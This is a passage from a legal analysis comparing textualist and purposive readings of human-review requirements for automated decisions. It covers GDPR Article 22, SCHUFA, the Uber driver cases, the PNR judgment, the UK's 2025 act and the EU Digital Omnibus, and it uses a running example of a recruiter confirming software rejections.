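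Regulations that a California agency makes under a power to "make law" bind the state's courts as firmly as statutes do, while an agency's interpretation of the law can only persuade them. Bloomberg Law's *California Was Decades Ahead of Loper Bright on Agency Deference* (2025) traces this approach back nearly 30 years. The privacy agency's three-part definition of human involvement is a regulation, so it should carry much more weight than the agency's guidance.

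Colorado's highest court gives agencies' views due consideration but does not treat them as binding. However, the 2026 act expressly instructs the attorney general to "clarify and implement" its requirements, and the rules on human review rest on that instruction. A rule explaining what "default" means would easily fit those words, but a rule requiring ten minutes of review for every file would be harder to defend as clarification.

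### Predictability, notice and literal compliance

Textualists say their method makes law predictable. According to *The Canon Wars* (Krishnakumar 2018), Scalia and Garner's book on interpretation offers 57 canons and credits them with bringing greater certainty. A rival book by William Eskridge denies that a handful of canons, applied mechanically, can completely answer questions of interpretation. Nourse (2019) argues from the Supreme Court's 2018 decisions that a shared commitment to the text has not produced shared results. The two readings of "based solely" support the same conclusion. A company could probably predict how a textualist would apply Colorado's definition to a score-checker, but that is due as much to the definition's drafting as to the method.

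The argument from fair notice is stronger. A company should be able to find out what the law requires before a regulator punishes it. The company can read the words of a rule, but not a purpose that nobody wrote down. Human review has many possible purposes, so a company could build a process around one and then pay a fine for neglecting another.

Still, fair notice does not always favour the company. Someone who reads that a natural person reviewed their application will assume the person looked at it, and a company can hardly claim surprise when a court reads "review" as its own applicants would. The argument is also weaker when a company gets a warning first. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of an earlier version of the state's bill described a 60-day notice and a chance to fix the violation where possible, and the enacted law's enforcement section still lists a "right to cure".

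Manning's argument from democratic authority depends on the wording being a compromise. The successive versions of SB 947 suggest that it sometimes is, but the Supreme Court observed in *Loper Bright* that many or perhaps most statutory ambiguities may be unintentional. If nobody in the legislature thought about how long a review should take, legislators struck no bargain on that point for a judge to upset. The argument can also support a demanding reading. Nelson associates textualism with taking at face value a legislature's apparent choice between a precise rule and an open standard. A legislature that wrote "meaningful review" chose a standard, and a judge who required only a signature would be changing that choice.

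One objection to textualism is that it invites literal compliance, because a deployer can study the words and do the least that satisfies them. The law firm ZwillGen, for example, notes that Colorado's act has no blanket exemption for decisions a human reviews, but suggests that some companies might still argue that the act does not cover them. To make that argument, a company would need a reviewer who checked every output alongside the relevant inputs and applied independent judgement. When a law's words are demanding, even a company trying to avoid it may have to do much of what the law's supporters wanted.

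The charge is much harder to answer when a rule's wording is weak. A Virginia judge who glances at an AI tool's recommendation and adopts it within a minute has satisfied the wording of the state's rule, because a human decision-maker was involved. Textualists can reply that the legislature should amend a bad rule, but people will keep receiving decisions under the old one until it does. The absurdity doctrine, which lets judges correct a provision whose result no reasonable person could approve, is unlikely to help, because a lenient rule is not absurd.

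## How a purposive reader supplies the missing purpose

A purposive judge faced with the 400 rejections would also begin with the words of the rule. The judge would then ask what the legislature wanted a reviewer to achieve, and whether someone who spends 72 seconds on a file can achieve it. If the legislature never explained why it wanted a reviewer, the judge has to work that out. Lord Sales (2024), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues that a rule's purpose comes from the rule itself and the system it belongs to. European and American judges look for it there in different ways.

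### The Court of Justice: wording, context and objectives

The EU treaties do not rank methods of interpretation, so the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can choose among them. Lenaerts, then the Court's vice-president, and Gutiérrez-Fons, who worked in Lenaerts's office, describe its practice in *To Say What the Law of the EU Is* (2013). The Court considers a provision's wording, context and objectives. In *CILFIT* (1982), it added that readers must take account of how far EU law has developed by the time the provision is applied. Textualists, by contrast, hold that words keep the meaning they had at enactment.

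The Court relies on purpose partly because EU laws exist in 24 equally authoritative languages, and the versions sometimes differ. *Stauder* (1969) concerned a decision that let people on social assistance buy butter at a reduced price. The German version and one other required buyers to present a coupon showing their name, while the rest required only a coupon that referred to the person concerned. The Court reasoned that the coupon was meant to get the butter to the right people. It could do that without showing a name, so the decision did not require a name.

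According to Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons, the Court never uses purpose to override clear and precise wording, because people must be able to rely on the law and because amending it is the legislature's job. The Court stays especially close to the wording in criminal matters. Where the wording allows more than one reading, the Court can reject one that would leave a provision without practical effect, choose the one that best fits the provision's objectives, or compare the consequences of each. It reasoned partly from consequences in *SCHUFA*, its 2023 judgment on credit scores.

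Critics complain that this method frees judges from the text and lets them extend the EU's powers and their own. Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons reply that the treaties are too open-ended for a purely textual reading. This argument supports the Court's approach to treaties better than its approach to detailed legislation. Petric thinks the label "a teleological court" is misleading and would call the Court "a contextualist court" instead.

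### The American legal-process school and Barak's theory

The best-known American version of this approach comes from Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, two Harvard professors whose 1958 teaching materials, *The Legal Process*, gave their school of thought its name. *Interpreting Regulations* quotes their advice that courts should assume a legislature consists of "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably", unless the contrary is unmistakable. The judge attributes to the statute a purpose that would make sense of it, without trying to discover what individual legislators privately thought. Hart and Sacks also warned judges not to give words a meaning they will not bear.

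Under this approach, a judge would ask why reasonable legislators would make a company pay someone to look at 400 rejections. They would be unlikely to do so just to have that person click through them. The standard objection is that this view of politics is naive. If "review" was a compromise between legislators who wanted real scrutiny and others who wanted a formality, a judge who assumes a single reasonable purpose gives one side a result it did not secure in the legislature.

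Some states have statutes that let courts consider a law's purpose when interpreting it. Under section 2-4-203 of Colorado's code, courts may, but need not, consider "the object sought to be attained" when a statute is ambiguous. Section 311.023 of the Texas Government Code gives courts the same discretion even when the statute is unambiguous. A Colorado judge who finds the phrase "default to the system output" ambiguous may therefore ask what the legislature was trying to prevent.

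Barak (2005), a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, sets out a general theory in *Purposive Interpretation in Law*. It separates subjective purpose, which is what a text's author intended, from objective purpose, which is what a reasonable author would have intended or what the legal system aims at. When the two conflict, the weight of each depends on the kind of text. Barak gives substantial weight to subjective purpose in a will and to objective purpose in a constitution.

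A recent oversight rule is like a will in that its drafters can be identified, and they are often still in office. But if they left no evidence of a shared aim, a judge has only objective purpose to work with. Barak openly treats judicial discretion as one component of purposive interpretation.

### Where to look for an unstated purpose

In the EU, the obvious place to look for a rule's purpose is its recitals, but a recital can be broader than the articles it introduces. Two recitals in the EU's regulation on air passengers' rights suggested that extraordinary circumstances released airlines from all their duties. The articles allowed that defence only against the duty to pay compensation, and in *IATA* (2006) the Court of Justice followed the articles. In *Sturgeon* (2009) it relied on one of the same recitals to decide that passengers could claim compensation for long delays, a right the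 articles did not expressly grant. Recitals thus have the most influence where the articles are silent, and a court then has the least text to check them against.

Drafting history can show which options the legislature rejected. The European Commission once proposed requiring natural mineral water to have "properties favourable to health", but the Council dropped the phrase. The Court concluded that the water needed no such properties. The same reasoning would weaken a strict reading of Virginia's rule on AI in criminal justice, because the General Assembly passed over a draft that required review and approval and chose "involvement" instead. But legislators can change a phrase for many reasons, and some may have thought the new one just as strong.

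Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons report other objections to drafting history. Several institutions make EU law, and their members can agree on a text while disagreeing about what it means. Old documents can also tie a law to outdated assumptions, and many are carelessly written. Max-EuP 2012's *Interpretation of EU Law* describes the Court as rarely using this material, while Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons expect it to become more important as more of it is published. The Court still gives no legal weight to declarations made during drafting unless the final wording refers to them. It would probably ignore Delegate Hayes's radio interview, as textualists would.

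A judge can also ask what had gone wrong before the legislature acted. Suppose Michigan had responded to the MIDAS scandal with a statute requiring "human review" of every fraud accusation. Most of the unreviewed accusations were false, and the agency had also penalised people who never saw its questions. A judge who thinks the statute was meant to prevent false accusations will want reviewers to examine the evidence, while one who thinks it was meant to stop the agency from punishing people unheard will want reviewers to contact the accused.

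The Court also infers purpose from neighbouring provisions, because it presumes that a rational legislature includes nothing redundant. *Elgafaji* (2009) concerned an EU directive that protects people who would face "serious harm" if sent home. One paragraph covers torture and inhuman treatment, and another covers threats from "indiscriminate violence" in armed conflict. The Dutch government wanted an Iraqi couple who relied on the armed conflict paragraph to prove that someone was targeting them personally. The Court replied that this requirement would make the paragraph redundant.

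If a law requires a review before rejection and also lets rejected applicants appeal to a human, the review should achieve something the appeal does not, such as protecting people who never appeal. But legislators often negotiate safeguards separately and may duplicate them by accident, which weakens this inference.

Finally, if a provision has more than one meaning, the Court prefers one that respects fundamental rights and general principles. In *Sturgeon* the principle was equal treatment. Some passengers whose flights were cancelled could claim compensation for losing three hours, so the Court gave passengers with three-hour delays the same right. Advocate General Sharpston, who advised the Court on the case, agreed about equal treatment but thought "the actual selection of a magic figure" belonged to the legislature. A judge who derived a minimum review time from the right to data protection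 would face the same objection.

### How specific the purpose should be

These sources usually support several purposes, some much more specific than others, and the judge's choice among them can decide the case. Lawyers call this the level-of-generality problem.

Suppose a rule requires a natural person to review each rejection of a job applicant before the company sends it. If its purpose is to "protect people", a judge still can't tell how thorough the review must be, because anything from a signature to a full rehearing gives applicants some protection. If its purpose is to catch wrongful refusals, the reviewer needs evidence besides the software's score, and an enforcer can measure how many mistakes the reviewer finds. If its purpose is to catch wrongful refusals of people with unusual careers, the reviewer could even skip the routine files. But the rule mentions neither mistakes nor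 careers, so a judge who decides the case on one of these narrower purposes may have invented it.

A general purpose can favor a broader or narrower reading without establishing how far to go. In *Lindqvist* (2003) the Court gave "data concerning health" a wide meaning because the directive protected private life, but the same purpose would support a wide reading of nearly every term in the directive. Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons also report the legal scholar Gerard Conway's objection that when the Court reasons from the EU's deepest aims, it pre-empts decisions that belong to democratic politics.

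The details of a rule can narrow the choice of purpose. This one covers rejections but not acceptances, which suggests that its drafters cared more about people wrongly refused than about accurate hiring in general. It also requires review before the rejection goes out, so it is not mainly a way to hear appeals. Both details fit a concern with wrongful refusals, but they fit individual justice equally well. The judge need not choose between these two purposes when a review fails under both. For example, a reviewer who never opens a file cannot catch most mistakes or weigh anyone's circumstances.

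### Air passengers and review "by non-automated means"

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice derived detailed duties from a brief requirement for human review. The EU's 2016 directive on passenger name records requires airlines to send booking data on passengers entering or leaving the EU to a national passenger information unit. The unit may compare the data with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Under Article 6(5), staff must individually review every match "by non-automated means" to verify whether an authority such as the police "needs to take action". The article states the immediate aim of the review but sets no method or standard for it.

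A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the national law implementing the directive. Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether the directive itself was valid. Lenaerts, by then the Court of Justice's president, presided over the case.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) found that the system seriously interfered with privacy and data protection because it analysed every air passenger, suspected or not. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows such interference only where it is strictly necessary. The judges noted that human review in 2018 and 2019 had shown at least five out of six people identified by the software to be wrong matches. The system's suitability therefore "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check.

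This gave the judges a purpose specific enough to settle questions. Reviewers were meant to find as many false matches as possible and to exclude discriminatory results. The judges also applied the principle that a court should prefer a reading that keeps a law valid. They upheld the directive, but only on a reading that required much more of the review.

| Subject | In the directive | What the Court added | The Court's sources |
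|---|---|---|---|
| Method of review | Individual review of every match by non-automated means | Clear rules to guide reviewers, with objective criteria for checking whether a match is sound and free of discrimination | Article 6(5) and (6), recitals on automated decisions and fundamental rights, and the error rate |
| Records | Documentation of processing systems and procedures | Records of the human review too, so that its lawfulness can be checked | Article 13(5) and a recital on logging all processing |
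| Passing on a match | Only case by case, after review | No transfer without grounds for reasonable suspicion, or if the result seems discriminatory | The duty to review, and the directive's limits on the matching criteria |
| Weight of the review | No seriously harmful decision "only by reason of" automated processing | Authorities must consider the reviewer's result and, where applicable, prefer it to the software's | Article 7(6) |
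| Resources | "Adequate resources" for each unit | The "material and human resources" that review requires | The advocate general's opinion |
| Software | "Pre-determined" criteria | No self-learning system that can change its criteria without human review | The word "pre-determined", the need for workable review, and the right to a judicial remedy |

Some of these additions are closer to the text than others. The directive already required documentation and a recital called for logging, so requiring records of the review added little. The ban on self-learning systems started from a word in the directive, and the Court supported it by arguing from purpose that a reviewer has nothing to check if nobody can tell why a program produced a match. The review criteria are furthest from the text, since Article 6(5) does not mention any. The Court derived them mainly from the error rate and the rights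 at stake.

The title of one commentary, *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, sums up the main objection. The commentary points to the review criteria and to the Court's cut in the period for keeping ordinary passengers' data, from five years to six months. Legislators had written "five years" into the text, and the Court could have struck the provision down and let them choose a new figure. *Case C-817/19* (Duroy, 2023) describes the ruling more neutrally, saying that the Court held the directive compatible with the Charter but "strictly circumscribed" how states could put it into national law.

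The objection is weaker for the human review than for the retention period. The retention period is a number, which leaves little to interpret, whereas "individually reviewed" leaves open how reviewers should work. Article 6(5) at least stated what they had to verify, and the legislature asked in a recital for the directive to be applied with full respect for fundamental rights.

Enforcers should still be careful about copying the result. The new duties fell on states and public authorities, not on a company that could be fined for missing them. The Court also had strong evidence of error and a directive whose validity was in question, while a regulator reading a rule on recruitment software may have neither.

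### The 400 rejections under both readings

The quick reader opened all 400 applications but tended to trust the software, while the score-checker opened only four. The table compares the results a textualist and a purposive enforcer would reach under the different wordings, assuming the purposive enforcer has good evidence that the rule is meant to catch wrongful refusals.

| Wording | Textualist result | Purposive result |
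|---|---|---|
| "Involvement" of a human | Both reviewers comply | The score-checker fails; the quick reader complies if quick reading catches mistakes |
| "Reviewed by a natural person" | The quick reader complies; the score-checker does not | The score-checker fails; the quick reader complies if quick reading catches mistakes |
| "Not based solely on automated processing" | On the better reading, the law covers the score-checker's 396 unread cases and none of the quick reader's | The same for the score-checker; the quick reader's cases might be covered if the reading had no real influence, but "solely" leaves little room for this |
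| "Does not default to the system output" | The score-checker fails; the quick reader may fail | The score-checker fails; the quick reader probably fails if the presumption in the software's favour hid mistakes |

The two readings mostly agree about the score-checker, except when the wording is as weak as "involvement". For the quick reader, the textualist asks whether the reviewer read the applications, while the purposive enforcer asks whether reading them that way worked. The enforcer could test this by having recruiters re-examine a sample of the confirmed rejections. If the software had wrongly rejected 40 people and the quick reader had reversed four of those rejections, the textualist would consider the review poor, but the purposive enforcer would consider it a breach.

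A purposive reading can be more lenient than a textual one. Suppose the software had rejected all 400 applicants for lacking a required licence, and the reviewer checked each name against the official register without opening the applications. A textualist could hold that nobody reviewed the applications. A purposive enforcer could accept the check because it would catch nearly every mistake that mattered, much as the Court in *Stauder* accepted a coupon without a name.

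Textualists and purposive judges both start with the words in context, and neither claims a power to override clear wording. In *Reading Law*, Scalia and Garner, both textualists, favour a "textually permissible interpretation that furthers rather than obstructs the document's purpose", and they prefer a reading that keeps a law valid to one that does not. If "review" could mean either reading an application or glancing at a score, and the statute's text showed a concern with mistakes, a textualist could choose the stricter meaning for the same reason as a purposive judge.

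Textualists and purposive judges still disagree about where a purpose may come from and what a judge may do with it. Textualists take it from the enacted text and use it to choose between meanings the words already allow. Purposive judges also look to recitals, history and fundamental rights, and may infer duties that the purpose seems to require. If the recruitment company kept no record of how its reviewer worked, a purposive enforcer who followed *Ligue des droits humains* might treat the missing records as a breach. Unless the law required records, a textualist would conclude only that their absence made it harder to prove whether anyone had reviewed the applications.

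## The EU and UK rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018, and regulators and courts still disagree about how much a human must do before a decision stops being "based solely on automated processing". The UK kept the article when it left the EU and rewrote it in 2025. EU legislators are now negotiating their own rewrite.

### The article word by word

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but only those that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR does not define "decision". Under Recital 71, a decision "may include a measure", which widens the term slightly. The recital's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

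A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or status, for example by ending a contract or refusing a state benefit. The phrase "similarly significant" is vaguer. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities jointly adopted guidelines on automated decisions, which apply the phrase to decisions that could seriously affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, such as refusals of credit, health care or jobs. All 400 rejections in the recruitment example would meet this part of the test, regardless of how the reviewer worked.

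The dispute would therefore be about "based solely on". Comparing language versions, which helped the Court of Justice with the butter coupons in *Stauder*, does not help here because the French *exclusivement* and the German *ausschließlich* are as absolute as the English "solely".

Article 22 allows software to decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must offer safeguards, including the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

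Whether the article applies thus depends on human involvement before the decision, and the article also provides a right to human intervention afterwards. The purpose of the later intervention is fairly easy to infer, because it appears in the same sentence as the right to contest the decision. Most disputes concern the earlier involvement, and the article contains no similar clue to its purpose.

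Recital 71 gives a limited indication of the rule's purpose. It calls on organisations to use sound statistical methods, correct inaccuracies, minimise the risk of errors and prevent discrimination. A purposive reader can infer that human involvement is also meant to reduce error and discrimination. But the recital directs these measures at the profiling itself, and an organisation could take all of them without involving a human. The recital also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, which the article leaves out.

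### What the drafters wanted

The rule is older than the GDPR. France's 1978 data protection act barred courts from basing any judgement of a person's conduct on an automated profile. It prohibited administrative and private decisions only if such a profile was their sole basis. The French legislature therefore distinguished partial from total reliance on a machine, and chose the weaker rule for companies and officials.

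The European Commission took up the weaker version in 1990, when it proposed the directive that preceded the GDPR. Lee Bygrave's *Minding the Machine* (2001) quotes the reasons it gave. The Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It feared that powerful institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" and leave them no influence over the result.

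The Commission gave another reason in its amended proposal of 1992. The output of sophisticated software has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The Commission said that software could assist a decision, but that human judgement also had to play a part. One of its examples was an employer who rejects a job-seeker solely because of a computerised psychological test.

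These two aims lead to different tests. If the rule is meant to let people influence decisions about themselves, both the quick reader and the score-checker fail, because neither heard from any applicant. If it is meant to stop people from deferring to machines, the score-checker fails, and the quick reader, who tended to trust the software, may well fail too.

Neither aim fits the wording well. The Commission feared in 1992 that people would give a machine's output far too much weight. A reviewer can do that and still give some weight to other things, and the decision is then not based *solely* on the output. The directive that the legislature adopted in 1995 kept "solely", and its recitals gave no reason for the rule.

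In 2014 the European Parliament voted for a draft of the GDPR under which profiling with serious effects could not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and had to include a human assessment. The final regulation has neither "predominantly" nor the required assessment. A textualist would read "solely" strictly without this history, and a purposive judge who consults it will find that it supports the same reading. The history is good evidence against extending Article 22 to every decision in which software had most of the influence. It is much weaker evidence about decisions in which a human took part but had no influence, because nobody in the negotiations needed "predominantly" to deal with that case.

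### How regulators read "solely"

Under the 2018 guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Someone who routinely applies the machine's results without affecting them does not count as human involvement. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

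Most of this follows from the words of the article, if a decision is "based" on whatever the decider relied on. Requiring the reviewer to have authority to change the decision is also easy to justify, since a person without it contributes nothing to the decision. The requirement to consider all the relevant data goes beyond the article's words. A reviewer who read only half of a file would still have based the decision partly on something other than the software, so this requirement makes sense only if the reviewer is there to do a job properly.

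Under the guidelines, the score-checker's 396 confirmations are solely automated decisions. The quick reader is harder to classify. An authority would have to decide whether a quick look at an application amounts to considering it, and whether the reviewer knew enough about the jobs to disagree with the software. Under the guidelines, organisations should also record how far humans are involved, and at what stage, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing, so an authority would naturally start with that record.

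National authorities have begun to address reviewers' working conditions. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on guidance about meaningful human intervention, which warned that time pressure or an unclear interface can affect a reviewer's performance. Unlike Article 22, the guidance also stated an aim for human intervention, which is to help ensure careful decisions and prevent an algorithm from excluding or discriminating against people, even unintentionally. This aim is close to recital 71 but differs from the Commission's concern in 1990 with letting people take part in decisions important to them.

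Article 22 could be read as a right that people must invoke or as a ban that applies automatically. In their guidelines, the authorities treated it as a ban, which settled the question in practice even though guidelines do not bind courts. The Court of Justice later agreed.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that predict how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had produced the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. OQ complained to the data protection authority in Hesse, lost, and took the authority to court in Wiesbaden.

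SCHUFA argued that it made no decision, because it only calculated a score and the lender chose what to do with it. The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court read "decision" broadly, relying on the reference to measures in recital 71 of the GDPR. The processing was automated because no human took part in calculating the score. The score also had a significant effect, because the Wiesbaden court had found that lenders refused almost all applicants with low scores.

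The Court then reasoned from the law's purpose that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The GDPR gives people a special right to information about the logic of an automated decision, but only against the organisation responsible for it. SCHUFA would owe OQ no such information because it had made no decision, and the lender could not supply it because it did not know SCHUFA's formula. The Court also pointed to the risks of error and discrimination described in recital 71, and to the danger that organisations would get round Article 22 by dividing the work between them. It left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law authorised the scoring.

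The Court read "decision" broadly but did not change the meaning of "solely". It treated the score as an earlier decision, made with no human involved. The test is how far the bank's result depended on the score, whether or not someone at the bank thought about the case. Some readers take the judgment to mean that heavy reliance on software now makes a decision solely automated. That reading goes further than the Court's reasoning, and it would make "solely" mean "predominantly", a word the European Parliament failed to get into the GDPR.

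"Draws strongly" is also a rather loose translation. The German version, which is the authentic one in this case, uses *maßgeblich*, and the French uses *de manière déterminante*. Both suggest that the score must largely determine the outcome, not just be an important factor in it.

If the recruitment company had bought its scores from an outside supplier, and its rejections largely depended on those scores, the supplier would be making automated decisions about applicants. The score-checker's clicks would not change this. A regulator might argue that the quick reader's decisions depended on the scores too, but the low override rate would not prove it. The regulator would need to know what the quick reader would have decided without the score.

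Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment to a case in which the software and the human decision-makers were in the same organisation. The public employment service used software to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work, while its counsellors made the final decision on each person's support. A lower court had held that the counsellors' role took the system outside Article 22. The Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back because the counsellors' formal authority did not settle the question, and the lower court also had to examine whether their decisions largely depended on the software's result.

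### Uber's drivers in Amsterdam

After its software flagged some drivers for possible fraud, Uber deactivated their accounts. The drivers challenged this in the Netherlands, where Uber's European business is based.

In February 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers, but Uber had not appeared in the case, so nobody tested the facts. In March the same court heard a contested case from other drivers and ruled for Uber. Uber said that its software only produced signals, which specialist employees investigated, and that deactivating a driver required two employees to agree. The court found that the drivers had not done enough to dispute this account, so it held that the decisions were not solely automated.

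The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in April 2023. The wording of Article 22 and Uber's basic account of its process had not changed, but the appeal judges expected Uber to substantiate that account. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating them. The judges therefore concluded that the human role was little more than symbolic.

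The two courts differed largely over proof. The district court accepted a description of a human process that the drivers could not contradict, because only Uber knew what its employees did. The appeal court put the burden of explanation on Uber, which had the records. This fits the GDPR's accountability principle, under which an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies.

The appeal judges also considered whether anyone had spoken to the drivers. An employee could influence a decision without such a conversation, by studying the trip data and reaching an independent view. The conversation matters more if the human is there to let people take part, as the Commission had wanted in 1990. But the judges may have treated its absence only as evidence that nobody looked closely. Either way, an organisation that wants to prove real involvement would do well to record what the affected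 person said.

Uber then failed to hand over the information the appeal court had ordered it to provide, and in October 2023 the district court set the penalty at €584,000.

The rulings on Ola, another ride-hailing company, dealt with an easier case. Ola's system automatically deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it classified as invalid. In 2021 the district court held that this was a decision with a significant effect, and that it was solely automated because no human intervened before Ola made the deduction. The court therefore did not need to ask what a human reviewer would have been for.

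### Rulings and fines since 2025

The main EU ruling of 2025 concerned the right to an explanation. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give that information to the authority or court, which would weigh the interests on both sides.

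The Court said the purpose of this right to an explanation is to let people express their view and contest the decision, as Article 22 allows. The ruling is clear authority that one aim of the safeguards that follow an automated decision is to let people contest it. It does not settle why human involvement *before* the decision should remove those safeguards.

Later in 2025, the Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for a similar failure. The company's software had rejected several customers' credit card applications although their credit was good, and the company did not give adequate reasons when the customers asked for them. Nobody had to decide whether a human had done enough, because the company was openly using software to decide. Failure to explain an automated decision is much easier to prove than a reviewer's lack of attention.

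### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the organisation reached the decision through profiling.

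This puts into the statute roughly what the EU's authorities had put into guidelines, which makes a textualist's work easier. The score-checker's confirmations plainly lack meaningful involvement. The quick reader's decisions are also easier to challenge than under the word "solely" alone, because a court can now ask whether a quick look at each file was meaningful, not just whether it happened. The instruction to consider profiling supports closer scrutiny where the software has evaluated a person's character or prospects than where it has checked a licence number.

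But whether a review is meaningful depends on its purpose. A review can work as a check for errors without giving the person a hearing, and the act does not establish which purpose counts. Parliament also gave ministers no aim to follow when they use their power to specify which cases count as meaningful.

The act also changed the consequences of too little human involvement. Under the EU's version, a solely automated decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. The UK now permits most such decisions on any of the usual legal grounds except one new ground, and keeps strict conditions mainly for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British recruiter who fails the test of meaningful involvement can therefore keep automating if it offers these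 safeguards, so much of the law's protection now comes from human review after the decision rather than human involvement before it.

Guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, reflects this division. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) covers the meaning of a "solely" automated decision in one chapter and "human intervention" in another, under the safeguards. The ICO published it as a draft on 31 March, and it was still a draft in June. The ICO plans to withdraw the previous version once it has finalised the new guidance, and to build on the new guidance in a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Its separate findings on how recruiters use such tools are relevant to what reviewers do in practice.

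### The EU's unfinished rewrite

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. The changes mainly concerned the exception for contracts, particularly the word "necessary".

In *Meta Platforms* (2023), a case on a different article of the GDPR, the Court of Justice held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable and there is no workable, less intrusive alternative. A human can make nearly any decision that software can, though more slowly, so the contract exception covers almost nothing if a human decision counts as an alternative. The 2018 guidelines avoided this result in extreme cases by allowing that a business with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need software to draw up a shortlist.

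The Commission proposed a broader rule that would let software decide alone where this is necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The accompanying recital, which the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces, explains that the fact that a human could make the decision does not prevent an organisation from using software. If several automated solutions are equally effective, the organisation should choose the less intrusive one. The necessity test would then compare automated solutions with each other rather than with a human decision.

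The Commission also reworded the opening of the article to say that software "may" make a significant decision alone, but "only where" an exception applies. Logically, this permits exactly what the old version does. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, still objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The objection has some force, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and the Commission's opening no longer mentions a right.

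National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, first resisted the changes to the structure of Article 22 and then compromised. A draft early in the year appeared to drop the changes, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted with approval. In April the Council's presidency reintroduced a milder amendment. This version preserved the prohibition, its limited exceptions and the reference to a right, according to the Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The three exceptions stayed as they are in the GDPR, and the clarification about contracts moved into recital 38.

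The text the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May again opens with the person's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. It also repeats the safeguards that let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. In June, the Council of the EU (2026) still had the point about contracts in the recital.

Moving a rule from an article to a recital changes who has the final say on it. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), Mikolaj Barczentewicz, a critic of the Council's approach to the whole package, complains that the approach "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and gives more interpretive power to regulators whose strict readings had prompted the reform. The complaint fits the contract exception well. A court might well follow the recital when it reads an open word like "necessary", but a regulator that preferred the strict test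 from *Meta Platforms* could reply that the article itself had not changed.

The governments agreed their common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks between the institutions can start only when the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), and Parliament has struggled to reach one. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and online privacy for its *Ranking* of the members. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that negotiations in Parliament had paused after a split within the largest political group, the EPP. The 2016 wording remains the law until both institutions agree on a text.

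The table compares what the versions would mean for the 396 rejections that the score-checker confirmed without opening the applications, assuming none involved sensitive data.

| Version | The 396 rejections | What it settles about purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, 2016 | Unlawful unless an exception applies; to rely on a contract, the company would probably have to show that people could not handle the volume | Nothing in the article; recital 71 points to errors and discrimination |
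| Commission proposal, 2025 | Easier to defend, because the company need not show that people could not have done the work | Where a contract requires a decision, a human one has no priority for its own sake |
| Council drafts, April to June 2026 | The company has the same argument, but it rests on a recital | The same point about contracts, with less authority; keeping the "right" gives some support to readings based on respect |
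| UK act, 2025 | Lawful if the company gives notice and allows representations, human intervention and contest | Involvement must be "meaningful", for no stated end; the safeguards point to contest |

The EU drafts would change little for a company whose reviewer skims every file. They keep the phrase "based solely on automated processing" and add no definition of human involvement, so the outcome would still depend on the 2018 guidelines, *SCHUFA* and how much proof a court demands. In the UK, the dispute would be over whether the reviewer's involvement was "meaningful", which ministers could settle by regulation.

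## The EU AI Act, which states a purpose in general terms

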